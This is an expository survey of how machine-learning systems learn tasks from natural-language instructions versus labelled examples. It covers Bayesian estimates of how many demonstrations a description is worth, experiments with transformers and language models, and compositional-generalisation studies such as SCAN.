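# Learning new tasks from natural-language instructions, compared with learning from labelled examples

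## What it means to learn a task from instructions rather than examples

A machine-learning system learns from instructions when it can carry out a task that someone has only described to it in words. In supervised learning, the field's standard method, people collect inputs, label each with the correct output, and fit a model to these pairs so that it predicts the outputs for new inputs. Supervised learning needs a new set of labelled pairs for every task, whereas a system that works from descriptions needs none for the task at hand. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues, have made it common to give a machine a task by describing it. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, note that the prompts these models receive in practice (the text they act on) mostly describe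 a task and seldom demonstrate it. Demonstrations become even less common as tasks grow longer, because a worked example of a long task takes a lot of effort to produce.

Some simple tasks can be given either as an instruction or as examples. Suppose the task is to write the fourth word of a sentence, and the learner is given "Today was a good day" with the correct output "good". That pair also fits the rules "write the second-to-last word", "write the adjective" and "write the word after *a*". A second pair, "She bought a red bicycle yesterday" with "red", rules out the second-to-last word, which would be "bicycle", but not the other rules. A third pair, "The children walked home in silence" with "home", rules those out because the sentence has no adjective and no *a*, but another rule might still fit all three pairs. The instruction "write the fourth word" states the intended rule directly.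 Efrat and Levy (2020), who introduced this task in *The Turking Test*, remark that one sentence asking for the fourth word is a more compact description than a dozen pairs of sentences and their fourth words.

### Two set-ups

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) defines the two set-ups. Each task has a set of inputs, a set of correct outputs and an instruction I. A task-specific model is a function M(x) = y that maps an input x to an output y. It is trained on labelled pairs from one task and tested on other pairs from that task. The input does not name the task because the model has only one. A cross-task model is a function M(I, x) = y, which also takes the instruction. Given the sentence "Today was a good day", it should return "good" for the instruction "write the fourth word" and "day" for "write the last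 word".

These functions need different tests. Instance-level generalisation means producing correct outputs for new inputs to a task the model trained on, such as when a model trained to pick out the fourth word of a sentence gets a new sentence. Task-level generalisation means producing correct outputs for a task the model had no training examples of. To test it, researchers divide tasks into non-overlapping seen and unseen sets, train the model on the instructions, inputs and outputs of the seen tasks, and then give it only the instruction and inputs of an unseen task.

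Two years earlier, Radford, Wu and colleagues had expressed the same distinction in terms of probability in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A system with a single task estimates p(output | input). A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the right output for an input depends on the task. Engineers had often built the task into the architecture, for instance by giving each task its own components. Radford and colleagues adopted the simpler idea of writing the task as text, so that a translation example becomes one sequence made up of the words "translate to french", the English text and the French text.

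The task in the formula can be specified by a description in words or by something else, such as a set of examples. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) contrasts classical learning theory, where the task is fixed and training builds it into the predictor, with prediction from a prompt, where information about the task is an argument of the predictor. In that paper, the argument is a set of examples. *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (2022) treats the set-ups as members of one family, in which each task may come with a description, examples, or both. At one extreme is ordinary supervised learning, which has a single task with examples and no description. At the other is prompting a language model with task descriptions and no examples. What the paper calls instruction learning lies between these extremes: the learner gets descriptions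 and examples for some tasks and must then perform the others.

### How a language model comes to take instructions

Current systems reach M(I, x) = y in stages. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict unlabelled text at very large scale. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning then changes the weights through further training, traditionally on labelled pairs from one task. It typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3.

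Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on many tasks at once, with each item presented as an instruction, an input and the correct output. In-context learning is performing a task from the instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A zero-shot test gives the model only an instruction, while a few-shot test adds a few demonstrations, which are inputs with their correct outputs. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window.

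Instruction tuning is supervised learning on labelled examples. Every item in the training set has an input and a correct output, and the training procedure is standard. The difference is that the input includes an instruction, and the labels come from tasks other than the one the user will eventually want. In *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) describe example-driven and instruction-driven learning as two kinds of supervised learning, and use the term "indirect supervision" for using labels from one set of tasks in place of labels for another.

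Generalising to new tasks can be treated as generalising to new inputs, where each input is a task description. A training set then contains only as many independent examples as it has tasks. Radford and colleagues argued in 2019 that because machine-learning systems of the time needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well, multitask training might need hundreds to thousands of tasks. The two most ambitious efforts they knew of had used 10 and 17. Counted this way, Natural Instructions, the dataset that Mishra and colleagues built, has 193,000 labelled items but only 61 tasks from which a model can learn to generalise to new ones.

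### Where examples and instructions differ

Each labelled example shows the correct output for one input, and the learner has to infer the rule, whereas an instruction states all or part of the rule, which the learner then has to apply. *Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012), a review of how people learn from instructions, illustrates the difference with the task "lift the red items". A learner who only watches sees someone lift a red dotted hat and then a red dotted shirt, and may guess that the task concerns red dotted clothes. After seeing a red striped shoe lifted, the learner broadens the guess to red clothes, and only after a red striped ball to red items.

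Instructions vary greatly in how much of the rule they contain. Nguyen and colleagues model a description as a prior over tasks, a statement of which tasks are likely before the learner has seen any examples, and measure its value by the number of demonstrations it could replace. They use *specificity* to mean how much a description narrows down the task. "Write this report as an accountant" has low specificity, while a step-by-step workflow has high specificity.

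Efrat and Levy argue that instructions are a strict generalisation of few-shot prompts. An instruction can include a few-shot prompt unchanged, so it can express whatever the prompt can. It can also rule things out, which a few-shot prompt cannot do. For example, the guidelines for NewsQA, a collection of questions about news stories, forbid questions that begin with "why". Someone restricted to examples would have to show many other questions and hope the reader notices that none of them begins with "why".

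Examples can also convey prohibitions if some are marked "wrong", but that mark is itself an instruction. The instructions that Mishra and colleagues collected include negative examples of this sort, next to a field for things to avoid. The argument therefore still seems right about what the two formats can express. A model may not obey a prohibition, however, and GPT-2, which Efrat and Levy tested, broke this one in about half of its outputs. The argument also doesn't imply that words suffice without examples. Cole and colleagues mention the professional tennis backhand as a skill that nobody can fully specify in advance, and Brown and colleagues observe that even people sometimes struggle to understand the format of a task until they see an example.

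Fine-tuning on labelled examples of one task stores the task in the model's weights, where it remains until further training changes it. An instruction is stored in the prompt instead, so it must be included each time the model performs the task, and replacing it changes the task. The model still relies on its weights to interpret the instruction.

Learning from an instruction requires prior knowledge that learning from pairs does not. To learn the fourth-word task from an instruction, a learner has to know what "fourth" and "word" mean and be able to count to four, whereas a network given enough pairs will find some function that fits them without knowing any English. Understanding the instruction may still not be enough to carry it out. Cole and colleagues recount studies from the 1960s and 1970s of patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain,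 who seemed to understand and remember the experimenter's instructions but could not follow them.

Learning from examples also leads to different errors than learning from instructions, because several tasks can fit the same examples and the learner may pick one that nobody intended. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. They used sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. Either feature could determine whether the correct label was X or Y. Participants saw one sentence with each label, but the two features changed together, so the examples didn't show which one mattered. They then had to label a third sentence. When the instruction withheld the category ("output X if the sentence contains a [category withheld]"), people scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When it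 named the category, they scored 100% on five of the six tasks.

People didn't have to guess when the hidden feature was negation. They scored 100% without being told the feature, presumably because a "not" in a sentence stands out to human readers. A learner's existing biases can thus partly replace an instruction. An instruction is enough to identify the task only if the learner can use it. Among the language models of 2022, the largest ones with additional training on human feedback came close to people when the instruction named the category, while the others did poorly with the same wording.

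When labelled examples fit more than one task, adding more will usually resolve the ambiguity, as long as the competing features do not always appear together in the data. If they do, a model can score well for the wrong reason, and Brown and colleagues warn that this danger grows when a large model trains on a narrow set of examples. Instructions can be ambiguous too. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for "a table of world records for the 200m dash", which does not specify what the table should include or how it should look. Nguyen and colleagues add that even a precise instruction can describe the wrong task, because it is out of date or because its author meant it for something else. Repeating a vague or misdirected instruction does not improve it, but a few examples might reveal the problem.

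Describing a task is often easier than labelling examples of it, but good instructions still take work. Lou and colleagues point out that some tasks are too complicated or too expensive to label, that others have to start immediately, and that most users would rather describe what they want than assemble a dataset. Mishra and colleagues report that preparing a task for their collection, with its instruction, examples and data, took between 5 and 34 hours on average. Efrat and Levy rewrote each of their instructions by hand, tried the versions on a small set of inputs, and kept whichever worked best, so each instruction had already been through some trial and error on the task before the test began. Instruction-tuned models also need labelled data from other tasks, though their makers pay for that labelling once and spread the cost over every later use.

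### Three meanings of "new task"

Claims that a system performs new tasks are hard to compare because "new" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, a task is new if the model had no training examples of it. For instance, a model might train on grammar checking and question answering, then be tested on classifying questions by type. Held-out tests use this sense, but pretraining makes it hard to apply. Radford and colleagues searched the web pages they had used to train GPT-2 and found many passages where a writer happens to give a phrase in both French and English, such as a remark that "perfume" sounds somewhat better as "parfum". Nobody had labelled these passages, but they are demonstrations of translation. "No training examples" therefore normally means none in the fine-tuning set, and the pretraining text may still contain some.

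A task may instead be a new combination of familiar parts. Cole and colleagues describe an experiment in which each task combined three kinds of rule, which specified a property to judge, a way to compare two words, and a finger to press. A participant might have to press with the left index finger if the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for both words. Twelve rules, four of each kind, yield 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. Someone who has practised every rule can still face a new combination, and success then shows compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar parts in new arrangements.

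In the most demanding sense, a task is new only if its rules occur nowhere in the training text, as with a game invented for the test. A model cannot succeed at such a task by recognising it from training. The game must still be explained in ordinary words, so only the rules are new. Success on tasks that are new in one sense does not show that a model can learn tasks that are new in a more demanding sense. A model may do well on held-out tasks because they appeared in its pretraining data, and a model that can recombine familiar rules may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

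### What "learn" means when no weights change

If the weights stay fixed, it is debatable whether a model that follows an instruction has learned anything. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open, explaining in a footnote that their terms do not imply either that the model learns a task from scratch when it reads the prompt or that it recognises a pattern from its training. Later usage has been less careful. *The Prompt Report* (2024) observes that practitioners often reserve "in-context learning" for when the model seems to learn something new, while *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term to any adaptation to a given context, whether the context holds examples or instructions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that zero-shot prompting involves no learning in the traditional sense and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining.

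Some theory supports the deflationary reading. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that a model can learn a task efficiently from examples in its prompt if its pretraining text was a mixture of hidden tasks that included that task. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it. This conclusion depends largely on their assumption, because if the pretraining text already contains the task, the model mostly has to identify it. The theorem does not cover tasks outside the mixture.

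Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give the word a more literal sense. Most language models are transformers, networks made of blocks in which an attention layer brings in information from the rest of the prompt and passes the result to an ordinary network, whose first step is to multiply by a weight matrix W. Let *a* be what the attention layer passes on when the prompt lacks the instruction, and *a* + *δ* what it passes on when the instruction is there. The block then computes W(*a* + *δ*). The same result is available without the instruction if one changes the weights by some ΔW such that

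(W + ΔW)*a* = W(*a* + *δ*), which requires ΔW*a* = W*δ*.

The smallest change that satisfies this is ΔW = (W*δ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖². It has rank one, so it changes how W responds along only one direction. Reading an instruction is therefore equivalent, in its effect on the output, to a minimal edit of the weights.

The computer never makes this edit, and because the formula contains *a*, the edit would be different at each position in the text. Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that the equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it cannot by itself be evidence that a model has learned a task. For prompts made of labelled pairs, they add that in a simplified network with suitably chosen weights, the edit amounts to one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on those pairs. A prompt that only describes the task has no pairs for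 such a comparison. That leaves a behavioural sense of "learn", in which a system has learned a task from an instruction if it performs the task with the instruction and could not without it. An experiment can check for learning in this sense, which leaves open whether the model acquired the task or recognised it.

### The human benchmark

People constantly learn from instructions, and they do it quickly. Cole and colleagues coined the term *rapid instructed task learning* for the ability to perform a novel task from instructions, typically on the first trial. They compare being told the rules of checkers with discovering them by moving pieces until someone rewards a legal move. In two of the experiments they review, participants were about 90% correct the first time they attempted a task. Human performance is also the standard for following written instructions in machine learning. When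 Mishra and colleagues had people answer 240 items from 12 of their tasks, more than 96% of the answers were right.

Macaques in a related experiment took 20 trials to reach 90%, after months of training on the general procedure, which human participants pick up in seconds or minutes. This comparison somewhat favours people because, as Cole and colleagues note, the monkeys received no instructions before the first trial and had to learn from feedback. The figures therefore reflect different ways of learning as much as differences between species. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, did get verbal instructions, and carried out unfamiliar requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles" with 74% accuracy, about the level of a child of two and a half. Macaques can also reuse parts of tasks. *Cognitive Control*, a review of how brains direct behaviour toward goals, describes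 monkeys that learned three tasks with common components. Their brain activity represented each component in the same way across tasks.

Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, proposes that evolution did for people roughly what instruction tuning does for language models, giving them an inborn tendency to treat language as a guide to action. This is a position paper that makes predictions but reports no experiment. The first-trial results do not show whether the tendency is inborn, since the adults who produced them could have learned it over a lifetime of being given instructions. Kumar suggests testing toddlers on unfamiliar tasks and tracking how the ability grows alongside their language.

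## How many examples an instruction can replace in theory

An instruction and a set of demonstrations can specify the same task, so an instruction should be able to replace some number of demonstrations. That number depends on what the learner expects before it sees the prompt, so theorists usually calculate it with Bayesian statistics. In this account, the learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible task a probability. Each demonstration raises the probability of the tasks that fit it and lowers that of the others. The learner then predicts by averaging over tasks, weighted by their updated probabilities. In the fourth-word example, the instruction immediately puts nearly all the probability on one rule, while labelled pairs do so gradually.

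*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, applies this account to language models, where a prompt is informative because it narrows down the hidden task. Training on many tasks gives a model weights whose predictions can come close to the Bayesian ones without explicit calculation. That makes the model efficient on familiar kinds of task, but it also inherits the assumptions of its training data. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes prompts made of sums such as "51(?)36=", with examples whose answers were always one more than the true sum. With few examples, a language model used ordinary addition, and it switched to a + b + 1 only when given more.

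In this work, as in the theorem of Wies and colleagues, the prior comes from training and the prompt holds only demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues let the prompt supply a prior too. A description replaces the learner's broad baseline prior Q₀ with a narrower one, Q_desc, centred on the task it points to. Its specificity is the precision of Q_desc, which is one divided by the variance. Its reliability p is the probability that it concerns the right task at all. Given a description, the learner's prior is therefore

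p · Q_desc + (1 − p) · Q₀.

In this scheme, a slightly inaccurate description of the right task counts as less specific, while a description that is outdated or written for a different task counts as less reliable. Statisticians use the same formula in clinical trials to borrow outside data that may not apply to the current trial.

### A case to work by hand

Suppose the task is to predict numbers that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60. The demonstrations are numbers of this kind. The description states that the mean is near m = 510, with a standard deviation of 30. Bayes' rule weights each piece of evidence by its precision. The description's precision is 1/30² and a single demonstration's is 1/60², so the description counts for as much as four demonstrations, and c = 4. With n demonstrations that average ȳ, the best estimate of the mean is

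(cm + nȳ) / (c + n).

If two demonstrations average 540, the estimate is (4 × 510 + 2 × 540) / 6 = 520. The description has the same effect as four extra numbers that all equal 510. For the same two demonstrations, a more specific description with a standard deviation of 10 has c = 36 and gives an estimate of about 511.6, while one with a standard deviation of 60 has c = 1 and gives 530. More demonstrations reduce the effect of any description. With c = 4 and 36 demonstrations averaging 540, the estimate is 537.

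The expected squared error of this estimate is 60²/(c + n), compared with 60²/n for a learner that has only the demonstrations. Two demonstrations plus the description give an error of 600, the same as six demonstrations alone, so the description is worth four demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues call this number the description's effective sample size, since it counts the extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount. It is negative when the description makes predictions worse. Researchers can calculate it from just the errors with and without the description, so they can measure it for a language model even though nobody can determine the model's prior from its weights.

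### The value of a reliable description

In the example, the effective sample size is c, but it is larger when a task has several unknowns. Nguyen and colleagues study linear regression, where a task is a list of d weights and the output for an input x is w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, plus noise of variance 1. Predicting a house's price from five measurements would be such a task, with d = 5. The inputs are random, with variance 1 in each coordinate. Without a description, the learner knows only that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ₀². A reliable description (p = 1) gives a guess for every weight, and the true weights vary around the guesses with variance τ², so c = 1/τ².

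With the description alone, the guess for each weight has an error variance of τ². Because the inputs are independent and have variance 1, these errors add up over the d weights to dτ², which equals d/c.

Now take t demonstrations and no description. If every input carried the same information about every weight, t demonstrations would pin down each weight to a variance of 1/t. The total error would be d/t, which matches d/c at t = c. But random inputs cover some directions less well than others, and the poorly covered directions account for much of the error. For a learner that starts out knowing almost nothing, the exact average is d/(t − d − 1) once t exceeds d + 1. Setting the two errors equal gives

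d/c = d/(t − d − 1), so t = c + d + 1.

With d = 5 and c = 100, both errors equal 0.05 at t = 106. For a learner that starts with a little knowledge (τ₀² = 10), the value is t = 105.9. The formula is less accurate for loose descriptions because the baseline prior still matters. At c = 1, the formula gives 7, but the true value is 5.9.

The extra d + 1 demonstrations reflect how much a learner has to find out from examples, not how specific the description is. A description with c = 100 is worth about 117 demonstrations when a task has 16 weights and about 151 when it has 50. This extra value disappears as demonstrations accumulate, because they eventually cover every direction. The description worth 106 demonstrations at the start is worth 103 to a learner that has already seen 100. In the long run its value falls to c − c₀ = 99.9, the precision it adds to the baseline precision c₀ = 1/τ₀².

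If the learner starts out knowing very little, a description that removes only a fixed share of the initial variance is worth roughly that share of d demonstrations. Halving the variance of 50 weights would be worth about 25 demonstrations.

### Descriptions that leave something out

Most instructions specify only part of a task. In the regression model, a partial description gives precise guesses for k of the d weights and leaves the rest unspecified. The values below are for an ideal learner with d = 5, τ₀² = 10 and c = 100.

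| Weights described | Worth before any demonstrations | Worth after 100 | Limit after many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.0 | 11.4 | 20.0 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.1 | 25.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 of 5 | 3.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| 4 of 5 | 4.6 | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| 5 of 5 | 106 | 103 | 99.9 |

Describing all five weights instead of four raises the description's initial value from 4.6 to 106, because undescribed weights dominate the error. When the description covers three weights, the other two contribute 2 × 10 = 20 to the error, and the three precise guesses add only 0.03. Three demonstrations alone would also leave two directions undetermined, with an error of about 20, so they do nearly as well as the description.

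Demonstrations then raise the value of a partial description, although they lower that of a complete one. Once examples have filled in the missing weights, the precise guesses for the others begin to matter. In the long run, a partial description is worth the precision it adds, averaged over all the weights, which is k(c − c₀)/d. An omission is therefore very harmful in this model if the learner gets only the instruction, but much less so if it also gets a few examples. This assumes the learner has no good guess about the omitted part. A language model will often have one from pretraining, such as the usual layout of a table, so leaving that out should do less harm.

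### Descriptions that may be wrong

Suppose one description in ten concerns the wrong task, so p = 0.9, and the learner has no demonstrations to check it against. Its best policy is to hedge by using 0.9m in place of m. Take the extreme case in which a correct description gives the weights exactly. Nine times in ten the hedge costs (0.1)² = 0.01 of the baseline variance τ₀². The tenth time, the guess has nothing to do with the true weight, and the error is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81 times τ₀². The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.81 = 0.19, which equals 1 − p². Almost all of it comes from the one case in ten. For a description of finite precision the full formula is

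error = [(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²] · d.

Making the description more specific does not remove the first term. With d = 5 and τ₀² = 10, the error is 50 without a description and never below 9.5 with this one, compared with 0.05 for a reliable description at c = 100. A learner without a description needs about 4.7 demonstrations to get from 50 to 9.5, so the description's value cannot exceed about 4.7. For a learner with a very vague baseline prior, the ceiling is p²d, which is 4.05 here. In that case, t demonstrations settle t of the d directions and leave a share (d − t)/d of the error, which equals 1 − p² when t = p²d. Raising c from 1 to 100 multiplies a reliable description's value by about eighteen, but raises this description's value only from 4.1 to 4.7.

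The exact ceiling is specific to linear regression, but a ceiling exists more generally. Nguyen and colleagues show that for any pair of priors with finite variance, the error without demonstrations is at least 1 − p times the baseline error.

Demonstrations raise the ceiling because they provide evidence of whether the description fits. After 100 of them, the description with c = 100 and p = 0.9 is worth 83.5 demonstrations, and its long-run limit is 89.9. Its value recovers slowly at first. It is still 4.6 after three demonstrations, 6.7 after five (as many as there are weights), and 18.5 after eight. The learner never becomes certain that the description was right, since a description of some other task can match by luck, but at d = 5 this remaining doubt barely reduces the description's value.

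A reliable but loose description, with c of about 0.52, is also worth 4.7 demonstrations at first, and 0.45 after 100 demonstrations. A test without demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish a vague instruction from a detailed one that may be wrong, although adding a few examples is worthwhile only for the detailed one. Nguyen and colleagues so recommend including demonstrations with any instruction that might be wrong.

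### Transformers trained on the regression tasks

These values are for an ideal predictor. To test whether a network can learn to reach them, Nguyen and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on the regression problem with d = 5. Each prompt contained up to 20 demonstrations, and half of the prompts also contained a description, which was a single token that carried the guesses m. The researchers trained separate networks for each combination of precision (1 or 10) and reliability (1, 0.99 or 0.9). The prompts did not include c or p, so each network had to learn both from its training data.

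For reliable descriptions with c = 10, the networks extracted the equivalent of 14.3 demonstrations, while the ideal predictor extracted 16.1 on the same prompts. This gap of 1.8 demonstrations was the largest, and in every other main setting the networks came within 0.3 of the optimum. Even the largest gap looks small when measured as error, since the networks removed 98.6% of the baseline error and the ideal predictor removed 99.0%.

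The networks did less well when the reliability of descriptions changed after training. Those trained with one wrong description in ten still gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 when every test description was right, and so obtained only 60% of the available value. Networks trained on perfect descriptions and tested at p = 0.9 did only slightly worse when there were no demonstrations. With six or more demonstrations, however, their predictions were worse with the description than without it, because they kept using it when the demonstrations contradicted it. Networks trained with just 1% wrong descriptions did not have this problem. If the same holds for instruction tuning, training only on instructions that match their examples could teach a model to follow an instruction even when the examples show it to be wrong. This is a conjecture, because the experiment involved small networks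 and one kind of task.

### Other formal results

A task description can also give information other than a guess at the answer. Huang and Ge (2025), in *Task Descriptors Help Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, also use linear regression, but their descriptor gives only μ, the average of the inputs, and nothing about the weights. They analyse a transformer with a single simplified attention layer. Without the descriptor, the network multiplies the true weights by a matrix that depends on μ. This matrix changes from task to task, so no fixed network parameters can undo it. With the descriptor, the network can first subtract μ from the inputs. The remaining distortion is the same for every task, so fixed parameters can cancel it, and the error falls to zero with unlimited examples. They prove that an idealised form of gradient descent, from a suitable starting point, reaches this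 solution, and that it also finds the best solution, which is more complicated, when examples are limited.

In the experiments, networks with one, two and three layers all had lower error when the descriptor appeared next to each example. When it appeared only once, at the start of the prompt, as instructions usually do, it did not reduce the single-layer network's error. It did help the deeper networks, and the three-layer network did better with this format than with the repeated descriptor. The proofs cover only single-layer networks with the repeated descriptor.

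An ideal Bayesian predictor would not benefit from this descriptor. The weights are independent of μ, so once the examples are in the prompt, knowing μ adds no information about the weights, and the descriptor's effective sample size is zero. The descriptor helps a limited network by making the calculation easier. Instructions may help real models partly in the same way, and an account that treats a description purely as information about the task leaves out this effect.

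A description can also list the candidate rules. Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, trained networks on prompts that began with a short table of possible rules, each assigning 0 or 1 to every input, followed by examples of one rule. After three examples, the networks were right about 95% of the time with the table and about 80% without it. Transformers picked out the correct rule almost perfectly from new tables of familiar rules, and with 80% to 90% accuracy when all the rules were new. The table also made varied training more useful. As the number of rules in training rose from 8 to 32, accuracy on new rules late in the prompt rose from 80% to about 99% with the table, but only to 90% without it. Lin and colleagues point out that real instructions seldom spell out the candidates.

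Two further results concern prompts that are not in words. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), the prompt includes datasets from several related tasks, and a transformer learns to infer from them which prior applies to the current task. *Provable Benefits of Task-Specific Prompts for In-context Learning* (2025) studies prompts that are trained for each task. It proves that, in a simple attention model, the trained prompt accounts for the average of the task distribution and the examples account for the variation around it. Their roles resemble those of m and the demonstrations in the hand-worked case.

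### Language models with stated probabilities

Pretrained language models have never trained on these regression tasks, so Nguyen and colleagues gave them the simpler problem of estimating a mean. The prompt listed some numbers, stated their standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next number. A description added one sentence giving a prior mean and its standard deviation. The researchers tested six models on 200 tasks, running most of the models both with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) and without it. The table gives median effective sample sizes for a description with c = 36, taken over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations. Its last two columns come from a harder version, in which one description in ten was wrong.

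| Predictor | Always right, no reasoning | Always right, reasoning | 10% wrong, no reasoning | 10% wrong, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 28 | not run | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | 34 (ideal curve) | not run | not run |
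| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | 24 (ideal curve) | not run | not run |

Without reasoning, no model got even a third of the value that the description offered. The weight given to the description shows why. With a single demonstration, an ideal predictor gives the description a weight of 0.50, 0.80 or 0.97 when its stated precision, c, is 1, 4 or 36. In a larger run on 2,000 tasks, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning gave it 0.53, 0.48 and 0.49, so the stated precision made almost no difference.

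With reasoning, four of the six models predicted almost exactly as the ideal predictor did. They might have done so by relying on any description, since the more specific ones were also more accurate. To check, the researchers kept the same descriptions but stated a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. The ideal value then drops to 13.7, and GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B dropped to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated standard deviation. The two models with entries marked "ideal curve" averaged long lists so imperfectly that no number of demonstrations, up to the 64 tested, matched their accuracy with the description. The researchers measured them against the ideal predictor's learning curve instead. For the three open-weight models, the runs with and without reasoning also differed in software and settings, so the cleanest comparison is Claude Opus 4.6,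 where only the reasoning setting changed.

In the harder version, the prompt warned of a 10% chance that the description was wrong, in which case the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. To succeed, a predictor must notice when the numbers contradict the description. One that keeps its trust in the description fixed at 90% gets a value of only 0.3 out of a possible 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the ideal value with reasoning but gained about one demonstration without it.

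This success depended on how the warning was phrased. In a variant with a 50% chance of error, some prompts said only that the mean would be "unknown" if the description was wrong. With those prompts, GPT-6 Sol relied on the description almost equally however badly the numbers fitted it, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5 adjusted far less than the ideal predictor. When the prompt gave the range from 100 to 999, all three adjusted by about the right amount on average. The vaguer warning does make the problem harder, because judging whether numbers count against a description requires an idea of what they would look like if it were wrong.

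### From stated numbers to ordinary wording

Real instructions rarely include a standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on less formal phrasings, such as a mean of "about" 510, "give or take" 60. With four demonstrations and c = 1, the description should get a weight of 0.20. It got 0.72 with this phrasing and 0.93 with a plus-or-minus sign. Most replies repeated the stated mean. When the prompt called the figure an earlier estimate with a standard error, nearly all the replies that used reasoning were close to ideal. "Give or take" has no exact meaning, so the model's answers were not strictly mistakes, but they show that a model able to do the calculation may not do it when the wording is casual.

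A separate experiment gave the description entirely in words. The task was to sort messages into folder A or B by a hidden rule about two of six properties, such as whether a message requests a payment or concerns travel. A broad note named one of the two properties, which cut the possible rules from 60 to 20, and a specific note cut them to 2. The broad note doesn't help predict the folder by itself, because with or without it, exactly a quarter of the possible rules put any given message in folder A. It helps only when combined with sorted messages. After two sorted messages, the specific note was worth 11.4 further examples to an ideal predictor, 9.9 to Claude Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning. The Bayesian account therefore applies to at least some instructions in words, though these notes were short and unambiguous, and concerned a small, closed set of rules.

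A high effective sample size can mean that a model is good with instructions or that it is bad with examples. In the same experiment, GPT-6 Sol without reasoning got a value of 13.5 from the specific note, which is above the ideal, but its error with the note was almost five times the ideal predictor's. It learned so slowly from sorted messages that it would have needed many of them to match even this poor use of the note. This ambiguity also matters for claims from other settings, such as the finding in *Programming by Backprop* (2026) that an instruction used in fine-tuning can replace up to 100 examples.

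The measure is more helpful for working out why an instruction has little effect. Webson and Pavlick (2022) and a 2026 study of AGENTS.md files for coding agents both found little effect in some settings. The instruction may contain little information about the task, describe the wrong task, or repeat what the demonstrations already show. In each of these cases, an ideal predictor would also gain little from the instruction. The model is at fault only if an ideal predictor would gain a lot.

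Nobody can yet do this calculation for everyday instructions, because it requires knowing c and p. A word like "concise" or "professional" has no measurable precision, and a reader has to judge from context how likely an instruction is to be out of date. In the regression model, a description is also either relevant or wholly unrelated to the task. A manual with nine correct steps and one obsolete step is neither, and it would need a separate reliability for each step. Treating the manual as a description that is wrong one time in ten would probably understate its value, since most of its steps are always correct.

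## Small networks trained from scratch to follow instructions

A pretrained model's training text may already contain examples of a supposedly new task. Small networks trained from scratch avoid this problem because the experimenter generates all the training data, usually with a short program, and so knows for certain which tasks are new to the network. These experiments can show what kinds of training lead a network to follow new instructions. But the tasks are artificial, so the results don't show how well a large model handles ordinary requests.

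### New combinations of familiar words

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a left turn. The set uses 13 words and 6 actions, so a learner that works out what each word contributes can carry out any command, including ones it has not seen. The command is the entire input, with no separate item to apply it to.

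The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs in every experiment. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best design got 99.8% of the new commands exactly right. One network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, roughly 840 of them. But even a training set with 2% of the commands contained every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", so the test commands were new only as whole commands.

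A harder experiment held back every command that combined "jump" with other words. The network trained on "jump" by itself, which made up about 10% of the examples presented, and on every command without "jump", such as "run", "run twice" and "walk twice". It then had to carry out "jump twice" and thousands of other commands containing "jump". The best design got 1.2% of them right. When the experiment held back combinations of "turn left" instead, the best design got 90.3% right.

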